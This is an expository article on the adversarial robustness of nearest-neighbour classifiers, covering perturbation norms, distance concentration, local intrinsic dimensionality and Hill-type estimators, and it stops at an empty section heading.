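# Adversarial Robustness of Nearest-Neighbour Classifiers and Local Intrinsic Dimensionality

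## Nearest-neighbour classification and small perturbations

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) rule classifies a new input by giving it the most common label among the k stored examples closest to it. Nearest-neighbour search is also used for other tasks, such as finding similar images or spotting outliers in financial transactions. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep its answer when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the data. k-NN depends on how the stored examples rank by distance from the input, and in some data a tiny change is enough to alter that ranking. Researchers have linked this weakness to local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point.

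### The rule

A k-NN classifier does almost no work at training time. It stores n labelled examples, the stored points, each a vector of d numbers; d is the representational dimension. When an unlabelled input (the query) arrives, the program measures the distance from the query to every stored point and sorts the stored points from nearest to farthest. A stored point's position in that list is its neighbour rank, with rank 1 for the nearest. The points at ranks 1 to k then vote. For two classes with labels 0 and 1, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, write the rule as

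$$A_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Y^{(1)}(x) + \dots + Y^{(k)}(x) \ge k/2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $Y^{(i)}(x)$ is the label of the stored point at rank i for the query x.

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, studied the case k = 1. They proved that with an unlimited supply of stored points, its error rate is at most twice the Bayes minimum, the lowest error any classifier could reach when the classes overlap. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, concluded that half the classification information in an infinite sample lies in the nearest neighbour. For two classes, the error in the limit has a slightly tighter bound of $2R^*(1-R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the Bayes minimum, so if the best possible classifier errs on 10 per cent of inputs, the nearest-neighbour rule errs on at most 18 per cent. This guarantee applies to inputs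 drawn at random from the same source as the stored points and does not cover an input chosen to cause a mistake.

Such a mistake can occur, for example, with four stored points in the plane when a query moves from (4.9, 0) to (5.1, 0).

| Stored point | Label | Distance from (4.9, 0) | Rank | Distance from (5.1, 0) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | red | 4.90 | 1 | 5.10 | 2 |
| B (10, 0) | blue | 5.10 | 2 | 4.90 | 1 |
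| C (5, 8) | red | 8.00 | 3 | 8.00 | 3 |
| D (5, −9) | blue | 9.00 | 4 | 9.00 | 4 |

A and B have swapped ranks, so with k = 1 the label flips from red to blue. The query moved by 0.2, but any distance above 0.1 in the same direction would have flipped the label, since A and B are equally far from (5, 0). With k = 3, the swap doesn't change the label, because the voters are A, B and C both before and after the move, and red wins by two votes to one each time.

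### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone makes to an input on purpose so that a classifier gives the wrong label. Wang and colleagues offer the example of a stop sign, slightly defaced, that an autonomous vehicle takes for a yield sign. "Small" needs a measure, and the usual ones are norms, which assign a length to the vector v that the attacker adds. The Euclidean norm is the ordinary straight-line length,

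$$\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{v_1^2 + \dots + v_d^2},$$

while the maximum norm is the largest change in any single coordinate,

$$\|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

The Euclidean and maximum norms can differ greatly when there are many coordinates. If an image consists of 10,000 numbers, changing each by 0.01 gives a perturbation with maximum norm 0.01 and Euclidean norm 1. Changing a single number by 1 also gives Euclidean norm 1, but the maximum norm is a hundred times larger. The Euclidean norm always lies between the maximum norm and $\sqrt{d}$ times the maximum norm, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) explains that attacks on neural networks commonly look for a perturbation inside a ball of fixed radius under some such norm. A reported radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

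The Euclidean norm is the natural choice for a classifier that ranks by Euclidean distance, because moving the query by a length s changes its distance to any stored point by at most s. The length alone is not very informative, since it depends on the units of the data. Much of the theory therefore uses the relative perturbation δ, which is the length of the perturbation divided by the original distance between the query and the stored point that the attacker has chosen. In the example, moving the query just past (5, 0) takes a perturbation of about 0.1, and B started 5.1 away, so δ is about 2 per cent.

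### What the attacker moves

In the setting that Wang and colleagues study, the attacker can move the query but cannot alter the classifier. The attacker knows everything about the classifier, including the stored points and the value of k. For k = 1, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) describe a one-step attack in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*. The attacker picks any stored point of the desired class and moves the query straight towards it. As long as no two stored points coincide, the chosen point must eventually become the nearest. The query's robustness radius is the shortest distance at which any attack that moves the query could succeed. The distance moved in the one-step attack is an upper bound on this radius, because a shorter move in another direction or towards another stored point may also succeed.

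The attacker may instead move a stored point. Someone who contributes pictures to a searchable collection can do this, whereas someone who uploads a picture that a social network will compare with a collection of forbidden material controls the query. Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, takes a stored point that ranks too low to influence the decision and asks how far it must move to reach a better rank. The shortest effective move is again along a straight line. In the example, B must move a little over 0.2 closer to the query to overtake A, twice as far as the query had to move, because moving the query towards B also takes it away from A, while moving B changes only B's distance to the query.

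An attacker may want to move a query towards a target or away from it. For example, someone with a forbidden picture wants its match to drop out of the list of nearest neighbours. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) therefore covers both directions.

Data poisoning is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of stored points or adds new points. The effort required depends on how many entries are corrupted rather than how far one existing point is moved. Neighbour distances alone do not determine that effort, so the rest of this discussion leaves poisoning out.

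### Nearly equal distances

The robustness of a ranking depends on the gaps between the distances it sorts. Suppose the query is at distance a from one stored point and at a larger distance b from another. An attacker who moves the second point straight toward the query must move it exactly b − a to make the two distances equal. An attacker who moves the query instead must move it at least half that far, and half was enough in the example above because the query lay between A and B. The query may have to move much farther when both points lie in the same direction from it, because moving toward them shortens both distances together. A small gap therefore guarantees that a small move of the stored point can change the ranking, but a small move of the query may not be enough.

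In *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) call a query unstable for a given ε if most stored points lie within (1 + ε) times the distance to the nearest one. They proved that, under broad conditions, every stored point eventually falls within that range as the number of dimensions grows. This shrinking of the relative gaps between distances is called distance concentration.

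For a fixed number of stored points, the ratio of the smallest to the largest distance from a random query converges to 1 if the relative variance of the distance D between the query and a random stored point, $\mathrm{Var}(D)/\mathbb{E}(D)^2$, tends to zero as the dimension d grows. Dividing every distance by the mean distance gives values with mean 1 and variance tending to zero, so each value converges to 1. Since the number of points is fixed, the smallest and largest values also converge to 1, and so does their ratio. Independent coordinates meet the condition because the squared distance is then a sum of d independent terms, whose mean grows like d while its standard deviation grows only like $\sqrt{d}$. For coordinates uniform between 0 and 1, a distance typically deviates from its mean by about 6 per cent of that mean at 100 dimensions and 0.6 per cent at 10,000.

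In simulations with a million uniformly distributed points, Beyer and colleagues found that the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20. They also tested about 13,500 real images, each described by a colour histogram reduced to 64 dimensions. For 15 per cent of the queries, at least half the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest one.

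If all stored points lie within (1 + ε) times the nearest distance from the query, an attacker can make any one of them as close as the nearest by moving it at most ε/(1 + ε) of its distance to the query, which is just under 5 per cent for ε = 0.05. The farthest of the million points in 20 dimensions, however, is four times as far away as the nearest, so it would have to cover three quarters of its distance to the query, which is not a small perturbation. But an attacker seldom needs the farthest point, or even a typical one. Points at ranks 5 or 50 are much closer to the query, and the ratio of farthest to nearest distance gives almost no information about them. The perturbation an attacker needs usually depends on how similar the distances are among the near neighbours.

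Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, reinterpret the 1999 definition to mean that a search is stable if a slight change to the query does not radically change its list of neighbours. They pair the original theorem with a converse that Durrant and Kabán proved in 2009, which says that a sufficiently large database is stable whenever the relative variance does not vanish. However, the formal definition still concerns the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest as the number of dimensions tends to infinity, and it does not specify how far a particular query can move before its neighbours change radically.

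Concentration also does not always make the order of neighbours sensitive to random errors. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) add independent noise to every coordinate and ask whether the closer of two points still appears closer. If the difference between the two squared true distances grows faster than $\sqrt{d}$, the probability that the order survives tends to 1, even where distances concentrate and noise makes up most of each measured distance. If the difference grows more slowly, the probability tends to 1/2. The order survives in the first case because random errors largely cancel across coordinates. An attacker can choose errors that add up along one direction, so robustness to this kind of noise does not imply robustness to attack.

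### Why the number of coordinates is a poor guide

The number of coordinates alone does not show whether the contrast between near and far points will vanish, because the theorem's condition concerns the spread of distances, and adding coordinates need not narrow that spread. In the simplest counterexample, which Beyer and colleagues give, every coordinate of a point has the same value, so all the points lie on a diagonal line and the search remains one-dimensional however many coordinates there are. In another test, they drew two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ for each point and set its $i$-th coordinate to $a_i U_1 + b_i U_2$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are fixed constants. The points then fill part of a plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, and the contrast stayed at about the level of ordinary one- or two-dimensional data.

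Correlation between coordinates is not enough to preserve contrast. A third set of points in the same study had correlations between every pair of coordinates, and its contrast collapsed almost exactly as it did for points with independent coordinates. The data must vary in only a few directions or fall into clusters. A query inside a tight cluster is clearly closer to that cluster's points than to the rest, although those points may be nearly equidistant from it. This may not matter for a classifier, because if the points all have the same label, changing their order does not change the vote. Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger objected on related grounds to the view that nearest-neighbour queries make no sense in high dimensions, which they judged to rest on over-restrictive assumptions.

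Measurements on real data also show effective dimensions far below the number of coordinates. Furon estimated LID around the queries of six large collections. Image features with 2,048 coordinates often had values above 30, and three collections with 96 to 100 coordinates often had values below 5. LID was higher with more coordinates here, but all these values are a small fraction of the coordinate count. Lakshman and colleagues cite earlier work that found intrinsic dimensions of 12 to 19 in image representations with 128 to 512 coordinates. They warn that such figures are not very reassuring, because 32 dimensions were already enough to damage the results of common approximate search programs in their tests on synthetic data.

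A low fractal dimension can also be misleading. Beyer and colleagues consider points drawn from the corners of a high-dimensional cube. The corners form a finite set, so their fractal dimension, which describes how a set fills space at ever finer scales, is zero. Yet distances between these points concentrate even more than distances between points spread uniformly through the cube. A measure of dimension is useful here only if it describes the data at the distances where the neighbours lie, and those distances can differ from one query to the next.

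This leaves three questions. How far must a query or a stored point move before the ranks change? When does a change in the ranks change the predicted class, given that it did not in the example with k = 3? Can the distances around a query be used to predict how small a perturbation would change its class?

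## What local intrinsic dimensionality measures

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how steeply the number of stored points around a query rises with distance. It expresses this steepness as a dimension, by analogy with how a ball's volume grows with its radius. When the number rises steeply, the query's near neighbours lie at similar distances.

### From volume to probability

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball in three dimensions multiplies its volume by 8. In m dimensions the factor is $2^m$. Someone who knew only the volumes $V_1$ and $V_2$ of two balls with the same centre and radii $r_1 < r_2$ could therefore recover the dimension:

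$$m = \frac{\ln (V_2/V_1)}{\ln (r_2/r_1)}.$$

For a finite set of points, the number of points inside a ball can stand in for the ball's volume. If 30 stored points lie within distance 1 of a query and 240 lie within distance 2, the count has grown eightfold, as volume does in three dimensions, however many coordinates the points have. Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, traces this idea to Karger and Ruhl, who used it to analyse how much computation nearest-neighbour search takes. Their expansion dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest growth factor found when the radius doubles, over all queries and all balls above some minimum count. Because it uses the largest factor, one query beside a gap in the data can raise the value for the whole set, even when all the points lie on a line.

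Houle (2013), in *Dimensionality, Discriminability, Density and Distance Distributions*, moved from counts to probabilities. Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the query. Take two balls of radius r and (1 + ε)r, put F in place of volume, and let ε shrink to zero:

$$\mathrm{ID}_F(r) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0^+} \frac{\ln F((1+\varepsilon)r) - \ln F(r)}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)} = \frac{r \cdot F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

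The second equality holds wherever F is positive and differentiable. The derivative of ln F is F′/F, so for small ε the numerator is close to εr·F′(r)/F(r) and the denominator is close to ε. On a graph of F with logarithmic scales on both axes, ID_F(r) is the slope at r.

The LID of the query, written ℓ, is the limit of ID_F(r) as r goes to 0. This limit is natural because, with k fixed, the distance to the k-th neighbour shrinks towards zero as the number of stored points grows. F describes distances from one query, so each query has its own LID. *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* (2026) treats LID as a property of the query's location and the underlying distribution. A finite set of stored points gives only an estimate of it, for instance through the Hill estimator.

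### Sensitivity to distance

Houle also arrived at the same formula by asking how well distance tells points apart. A distance measure discriminates poorly at r if a slightly larger radius takes in many more points. He defined the indiscriminability at r as the relative increase in probability divided by the relative increase in radius,

$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0^+} \frac{F((1+\varepsilon)r) - F(r)}{\varepsilon \cdot F(r)},$$

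and proved that this too equals r·F′(r)/F(r). Close to the query, then, a radius 1 per cent larger holds about ℓ per cent more points.

That rule is accurate only while the change in the count is small, because growth compounds. With ℓ = 50, a ball with a 1 per cent larger radius holds 64 per cent more points (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64). The table starts from a ball that holds 100 stored points on average and shows the effect of increasing or decreasing its radius by 2 per cent, assuming the count grows as the radius to the power ℓ.

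| LID | Points after shrinking the radius by 2% | Points after enlarging it by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 104 |
| 10 | 82 | 122 |
| 50 | 36 | 269 |
| 100 | 13 | 724 |

Each count is also roughly the neighbour rank of a stored point at the edge of the ball. If a stored point moved 2 per cent closer to the query, its rank would change from 100 to about 96 with ℓ = 2 and to about 36 with ℓ = 50. The ranks in any one data set vary around these averages.

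LID can exceed the number of coordinates. In *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026) constructed three sets of points in the plane whose distances from a central point follow F(r) = r, F(r) = r² and F(r) = r⁴. For each set, they started with a disc holding about 120 points and enlarged its radius by 40 per cent, which should bring the count to about 168, 235 and 461. The LID values are 1, 2 and 4, although every point has two coordinates. In the set with LID 4, the density of points per unit area is zero at the centre and rises with the square of the distance, so most of the points in any disc around the centre lie near its rim. The points in the set with LID 1 are concentrated near the centre.

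### The power law near zero

The definition can be turned around to recover F from ID_F. Dividing ID_F(t) by t gives F′(t)/F(t), which is the derivative of ln F(t). Integrating between two distances r and w therefore gives

$$\ln F(w) - \ln F(r) = \int_r^w \frac{\mathrm{ID}_F(t)}{t}\,dt.$$

If ID_F(t) were equal to ℓ throughout, the right-hand side would be ℓ·ln(w/r). Separating that part from the remainder yields Houle's representation theorem:

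$$\frac{F(r)}{F(w)} = \left(\frac{r}{w}\right)^{\ell} \cdot G(r,w), \qquad G(r,w) = \exp\left(\int_r^w \frac{\ell - \mathrm{ID}_F(t)}{t}\,dt\right).$$

The equation is exact at large distances as well as small ones, so the function ID_F and the value of F at a single distance together determine the whole distance distribution. The factor G accounts for any departure from a pure power law.

Near the query, G disappears. For any tolerance η, however small, ID_F(t) stays within η of ℓ once t is small enough, and the integral is then at most η·ln(w/r) in size. As long as the ratio w/r stays below some fixed bound, the integral tends to zero as both radii shrink, and G tends to 1. What remains is

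$$\frac{F(r)}{F(w)} \approx \left(\frac{r}{w}\right)^{\ell}.$$

If points were spread uniformly over a surface of dimension ℓ, the number within an expanding radius would grow at the same rate, although ℓ need not be a whole number.

The bound on w/r matters because the theorem only compares radii of similar size and does not imply that F(r) is proportional to $r^\ell$. For example, if F(r) = $r^\ell$·ln(1/r) for small r, the LID is ℓ, but ID_F(r) equals ℓ − 1/ln(1/r), which converges so slowly that it is still 0.07 below ℓ at a distance of one millionth.

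Statisticians knew this kind of power law long before anyone applied it to neighbours. Extreme value theory studies the largest and smallest values in random samples, and the distances to a query's nearest neighbours are the smallest values in a sample of distances. In the 1930s Karamata described functions of the form $F(r) = r^{\gamma} L(1/r)$, where L is slowly varying, meaning that L(cu)/L(u) tends to 1 as u grows, for any constant c > 0. The logarithm in the last example is slowly varying. Mathematicians call F regularly varying with index γ. Houle proved that γ equals ℓ and that the quantity ℓ − ID_F(t) in his theorem corresponds to an error term in Karamata's. Furon starts by assuming regular variation, in the form that F(λr)/F(r) tends to $\lambda^\ell$ for every λ > 0 as r goes to 0.

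Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015) reach the same number in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* through a theorem of Balkema, de Haan and Pickands. Under broad conditions, the part of a distribution beyond an extreme threshold approaches a generalised Pareto distribution, whose shape depends on a single parameter ξ. For small distances, ξ is negative because no distance can fall below zero, and ℓ = −1/ξ. Researchers can therefore estimate LID with methods already developed for the tails of distributions.

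### Some distributions with known values

In the simplest check, data fill a d-dimensional ball of radius R uniformly and the query is at the centre. Then F(r) = (r/R)^d, so ID_F(r) = d at every distance up to R. For a query closer to the edge, ID_F(r) still tends to d as r → 0, but it drops below d once r exceeds the distance to the edge, because part of the ball of radius r around the query is then empty.

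If the data fill a wide plane uniformly inside a 100-dimensional space, then for a query on the plane, F(r) is proportional to r² and the LID is 2. Furon gives the corresponding result, ℓ = d′, for Gaussian data on a flat subspace of dimension d′ that passes through the query.

If the query lies at a height h above the plane, no data point is closer than h. F is then zero up to that distance, and the limit at r = 0 does not exist. Beyond h, the points within distance r of the query fill a disc of area π(r² − h²) on the plane, so

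$$\mathrm{ID}_F(r) = \frac{2r^2}{r^2 - h^2}.$$

This is about 11.5 at r = 1.1h and 2.7 at r = 2h. So the neighbours of a query slightly off the data can lie at similar distances from it, even though the data are two-dimensional.

Noise gives the data thickness, which makes the measured dimension depend on scale. Suppose points fill a long strip of half-width h in the plane and the query lies on the strip's centre line. Up to r = h, the disc of radius r around the query fits inside the strip, and ID_F(r) is exactly 2. At r = 2h it has fallen to 1.09, because at larger scales the strip resembles a line. The LID is 2 by definition, but if the nearest stored points are several times h away, the number of points within a given distance grows almost in proportion to that distance, so 1 describes their spacing better than 2.

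A Gaussian distribution shows how wide the gap between the limit and the observable values can become. With the query at the centre of a standard Gaussian in two dimensions,

$$\mathrm{ID}_F(r) = \frac{r^2}{e^{r^2/2} - 1}.$$

ID_F is 1.995 at r = 0.1, 1.54 at r = 1 and 0.63 at r = 2. In 100 dimensions the limit is 100, but a ball around the centre must have a radius of about 6.8 to hold one of a million stored points on average, and at that radius ID_F is only about 55. A data set of that size has almost no points close enough to the centre for ID_F to be near 100.

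In a one-page summary of his theory, Houle considers queries away from the centre of a Gaussian in m dimensions. As the radius r shrinks to zero, ID_F(r) tends to m wherever the query lies. It approaches m from below if the query is less than $\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations from the centre, and from above if the query is farther out. Houle interprets the first case as an inlier, whose surroundings become sparser with distance from it, and the second as an outlier, whose surroundings become denser.

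### Density

Two queries can have equally many neighbours within the same radius and still differ in LID. Amsaleg and colleagues illustrated this in 2016 with two distributions in the plane that have the same probability within distance r, but in one that probability grows faster at r than it would for a uniform scatter, and in the other more slowly. For example, two queries could each have 100 stored points within distance 1 on average, with counts growing as r² around one query and as r²⁰ around the other.

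| Radius | Average count when F grows as r² | Average count when F grows as r²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 121 | 673 |

If the two queries lie in the same space, the average density inside their balls of radius 1 is the same. Near the surface of the balls, however, a small change in radius passes ten times as many points for the second query as for the first.

Houle describes ID_F(r) as a normalised density, the ratio of F′(r), the probability per unit of distance at r, to F(r)/r, its average from 0 to r. If the data near a query become ten times as dense at every distance, both quantities rise tenfold and ID_F(r) stays the same. Similarly, adding stored points from the same distribution brings the k-th neighbour closer without changing the LID. An attacker then has less distance to cover, but the relative spacing of the neighbours still depends on ℓ. A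 density that varies with distance does affect ID_F(r), as in the Gaussian example.

### Other meanings of dimension

*Local intrinsic dimension* also has a geometric meaning. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the term for the dimension of the manifold containing a point. A manifold is a set that resembles ordinary flat space when viewed closely enough, and its dimension is always a whole number. This dimension equals Houle's LID when the data have a continuous, positive density on the manifold at the query, because the probability in a small ball of radius $r$ around the query is then proportional to $r^m$, where $m$ is the manifold's dimension. The two differ for the planar set with F(r) = r⁴, where the manifold has dimension 2 but the LID is 4.

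Global measures assign one dimension to a whole data set. One of them, the Hausdorff dimension, is based on covering the set with ever smaller balls. Houle proved that under smoothness conditions it lies between the lowest and highest LID in the set. For a line and a separate solid ball in three-dimensional space, that range runs from 1 to 3, and no single value describes neighbourhoods in both. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues estimated LID throughout several real data sets and concluded from its variation between regions that one global value is generally not sufficient.

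According to Chelly and colleagues, global estimates are typically higher than local ones, because describing a whole data set takes more degrees of freedom than describing its parts. For example, each point on a helix has LID 1, but principal component analysis, which fits straight axes to the data, needs three axes to describe the whole curve.

LID also depends on the distance measure. Multiplying every distance by a constant, as in a change of units, leaves LID unchanged. Squaring every distance keeps the neighbours in the same order but halves LID, by Houle's rule for transformed distances. For example, a query with LID 50 under Euclidean distance has LID 25 under squared Euclidean distance. Both values correspond to the same growth, since increasing a distance by 2 per cent increases its square by about 4 per cent. A LID value and a relative perturbation can therefore be combined only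 if both refer to the same distance measure.

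## Estimating local intrinsic dimensionality from neighbour distances

The distance distribution F is not observed directly, so LID has to be estimated from the distances between the query and its neighbours among the stored points. The most common method is the Hill estimator, which B. M. Hill published in 1975 for the tails of statistical distributions. It returns the exponent ℓ of the power law under which the observed distances are most probable.

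### The Hill estimator

Suppose s stored points lie within a small radius w of the query, at distances $r_1 \le r_2 \le \dots \le r_s$. The number s need not equal k, the number of neighbours that vote. If the power law holds up to w, a point within w has probability $(r/w)^\ell$ of lying within r. Differentiating with respect to r gives the probability density of its distance, $\ell r^{\ell-1}/w^\ell$. For independent distances the likelihood is the product of these densities, and its logarithm is

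$$L(\ell) = s\ln \ell - s\ln w + (\ell-1)\sum_{i=1}^{s}\ln\frac{r_i}{w}.$$

The first term grows with ℓ. The last term falls, because no distance exceeds w and so no logarithm is positive. The two balance where the derivative, $s/\ell + \sum \ln(r_i/w)$, is zero:

$$\hat\ell = -\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\ln\frac{r_i}{w}\right)^{-1}.$$

If the neighbour distances are slightly less than w, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and the estimate is large.

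Amsaleg and colleagues derived this formula for LID in 2015. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) describes how Levina and Bickel had reached nearly the same formula in 2004 by a different route. Levina and Bickel treated the data near the query as flat and evenly dense, so that points enter a ball growing around the query as a Poisson process, a model of random independent arrivals. The arrival rate depends on the dimension through the ball's volume, and they chose the dimension that best fits the arrivals.

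### Three divisors and the sampling error

If five neighbours lie at distances 0.80, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97 and 1.00, dividing each distance by the largest and taking natural logarithms gives −0.223, −0.128, −0.073, −0.030 and 0, which sum to −0.454. Dividing 5 by 0.454 gives an estimated dimensionality of 11.0. Some researchers divide 4 by 0.454 instead and get 8.8, and using 3 would give 6.6.

The formula with s applies when w is fixed before looking at the data. In practice w is usually the distance to the s-th neighbour, so that neighbour's log ratio is always 0 and carries no information. The other s − 1 distances behave like independent draws from the power law below w, so the likelihood has s − 1 terms and the numerator becomes s − 1.

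That version still overestimates ℓ on average. Under the power law, each value of $\ln(w/r_i)$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/ℓ. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of 1/ℓ, but its reciprocal is biased upward as an estimate of ℓ, because an average that is too small raises the reciprocal more than an average that is too large by the same amount lowers it. The sum of s − 1 such values has a gamma distribution, and the mean of its reciprocal is ℓ/(s − 2), so a numerator of s − 2 removes the bias exactly.

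| Numerator | Estimate from the five distances | Average estimate with 5 neighbours | Average estimate with 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 11.0 | 1.67ℓ | 1.02ℓ |
| s − 1 | 8.8 | 1.33ℓ | 1.01ℓ |
| s − 2 | 6.6 | ℓ | ℓ |

With 100 neighbours, the choice between s and s − 1 hardly matters. Furon uses s, as do Amsaleg and colleagues, while *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) uses s − 1.

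Random error is usually the larger problem. The standard deviation of the estimate is approximately $\ell/\sqrt{s}$, so the relative error depends on the number of neighbours and not on ℓ. Amsaleg and colleagues give the corresponding confidence interval, which at the 95 per cent level runs from $\hat\ell/(1+1.96/\sqrt{s})$ to $\hat\ell/(1-1.96/\sqrt{s})$. An estimate of 20 has an interval of 16.7 to 24.9 with 100 neighbours, and 18.8 to 21.3 with 1,000. The approximation is poor for very small samples, but the gamma distribution gives an exact interval. For the five distances above, this is 2.4 to 19.3, which is too wide to tell us much about the LID of a single query.

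Averaging over many queries reduces the noise, though the result depends on the kind of average. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) combines local estimates by their harmonic mean, which is the same as averaging the log ratios and then inverting. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations* takes the ordinary mean. For two queries with estimates of 5 and 20, the harmonic mean is 8 and the ordinary mean is 12.5.

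### Rival estimators

Amsaleg and colleagues compared the Hill estimator with several other ways of fitting the same power law. The method of moments uses the fact that the mean distance below w should be wℓ/(ℓ + 1). Solving for ℓ gives the mean distance divided by the difference between w and that mean. The five distances have mean 0.916, so the estimate is 0.916/0.084, or 10.9, close to the Hill value with the same divisor. The method of probability-weighted moments uses a weighted average in which each distance's weight depends on its rank, but Amsaleg and colleagues warn that this method is prone to numerical instability.

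Another family of estimators compares counts at different radii, as the expansion dimension does. The simplest version uses only the distances to the farthest neighbour and the one halfway down the list. In the example, 2 points lie within 0.88 and 5 within 1.00, which gives ln(5/2)/ln(1.00/0.88), or 7.2. Both the count comparison and the Hill estimator recovered the known values on the three planar point sets that Chelly and colleagues built with LID 1, 2 and 4.

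Amsaleg and colleagues first tested the estimators on samples of 10 to 10,000 distances drawn directly from power laws with ℓ equal to 2, 8, 32 and 128. All the estimators converged to the correct value. The Hill estimator and the method of moments needed fewer distances to converge than the count comparison did, and the estimates stabilised at around 100 distances.

Their second test used points on surfaces of known dimension, where the power law holds only approximately. They averaged the Hill estimates over all points and over 20 random versions of each data set.

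| Data | True dimension | Estimate from 1,000 points | Estimate from 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Surface of a sphere | 10 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Gaussian | 20 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Hypercube | 24 | 14.1 | 16.7 |

The alternative estimators based on moments and counts gave similar results on the Gaussian, with estimates between 15.0 and 16.0 from 10,000 points. Principal component analysis correctly gave 20 for the Gaussian, but it gave 3 for the Swiss roll, because the two-dimensional sheet is rolled up and so extends along three straight axes.

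When Amsaleg and colleagues added a little noise to a 12-dimensional curved surface in 72-dimensional space, the Hill estimate rose by 44 per cent. The estimate from a method that uses only the nearest and farthest neighbours rose by 115 per cent. Some increase is correct, because noise in every coordinate gives the surface thickness in all 72 dimensions.

### Estimates from about 20 neighbours

A hundred neighbours can be too many, because a cluster may contain only a few dozen points and outlier detection methods often examine 20 neighbours or fewer. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities* (Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, 2019) therefore extracts more information from the same points by also using the distances between neighbours. Twenty neighbours give 20 distances to the query and another 190 between pairs of neighbours.

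Estimating LID at each neighbour from its distances to the other 19, then averaging the results, fails because of what the 2022 version of the paper calls clipping. A neighbour near the edge of the ball around the query has many of its own nearest neighbours outside that ball. If the estimate includes them, it no longer describes the query's surroundings. If it leaves them out, more distant points inside the ball take their place, and the estimate usually comes out far too low.

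Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2022), in the extended version under the same title, avoid clipping by moving each sphere's centre as the sphere grows. They start a sphere of radius zero at each neighbour x. As its radius t grows to the neighbourhood's radius r, its centre moves in a straight line from x to the query. The sphere stays inside the neighbourhood because its centre is never more than r − t from the query. The value of t at which the sphere touches another neighbour v replaces the distance from x to v. They also start a sphere at the mirror image of each neighbour on the opposite side of the query, so 20 neighbours give 40 starting points.

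The method assumes that LID is nearly constant throughout the small neighbourhood. In the experiments of Amsaleg and colleagues, its estimates remained stable with as few as 20 points. They had notably lower variance than those of existing estimators, with comparable bias, and were more robust near outliers. The method takes substantially more computing time than the Hill estimator.

### Choosing the neighbourhood

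Using more neighbours reduces random error but brings in points farther away, where the number of neighbours may grow with distance at a different rate than it does near the query. *On the Use of Bagging for Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation* illustrates this with data shaped like a lollipop, a disc attached to a line. For a query on the disc, the number of neighbours at first grows with the square of the distance. Beyond the disc, it grows only linearly, so a large neighbourhood mixes the two rates. Curvature has a similar effect. *Manifold Dimension Estimation via Local Graph Structure* (2025) recommends comparing estimators over a range of neighbourhood sizes in which their estimates are stable, since the true dimension of real data is usually unknown.

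The number of neighbours can change the LID estimate by a factor of two, so an estimate means little without the neighbourhood size. For MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, Amsaleg and colleagues found a mean LID of 6.3 from 1,000 neighbours. Aumüller and Ceccarello (2021) found 13.9 from 100 neighbours in *The role of local dimensionality measures in benchmarking nearest neighbor search*, using the same formula on 65,000 of the images.

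Bagging reduces random error without enlarging s. The analyst draws several random subsets of the stored points, estimates LID at the query from each, and averages the results. This also makes the estimates less local, because the 10th neighbour in a subset containing a tenth of the data is about as far away as the 100th neighbour in the full set. Neighbourhoods widen in the same way when detectors of adversarial inputs estimate LID from a small random batch.

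Bagging with ten subsets lowered the mean squared error of the Hill estimator on all 19 synthetic data sets in the bagging study, and that of the estimator for small neighbourhoods on all but the Swiss roll. Averaging each query's estimate with those of its neighbours often reduced the error more, and combining the two methods worked best. However, the researchers chose the settings for each data set by minimising the error against the true LID, which is unknown for real data. For practical use, they suggest 5 to 10 neighbours and subsets of at most half the data.

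In high dimensions, the neighbours may never be close enough for the limit to apply. Around a point in a 20-dimensional distribution, storing ten times as many points brings the neighbours only about 11 per cent closer, since $10^{1/20}$ is about 1.12. Halving the distance takes about a million times as many points. This is why the estimate for the 20-dimensional Gaussian rose only from 12.5 to 15.5 when the sample grew tenfold. In the hypercube, most points are also close to a face, so part of the ball around each one is empty. These estimates of the limit are too low, but they can still describe how closely the distances to the available neighbours are spaced, which matters to an attacker trying to change their order.

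### Duplicates, rounded coordinates and mixtures

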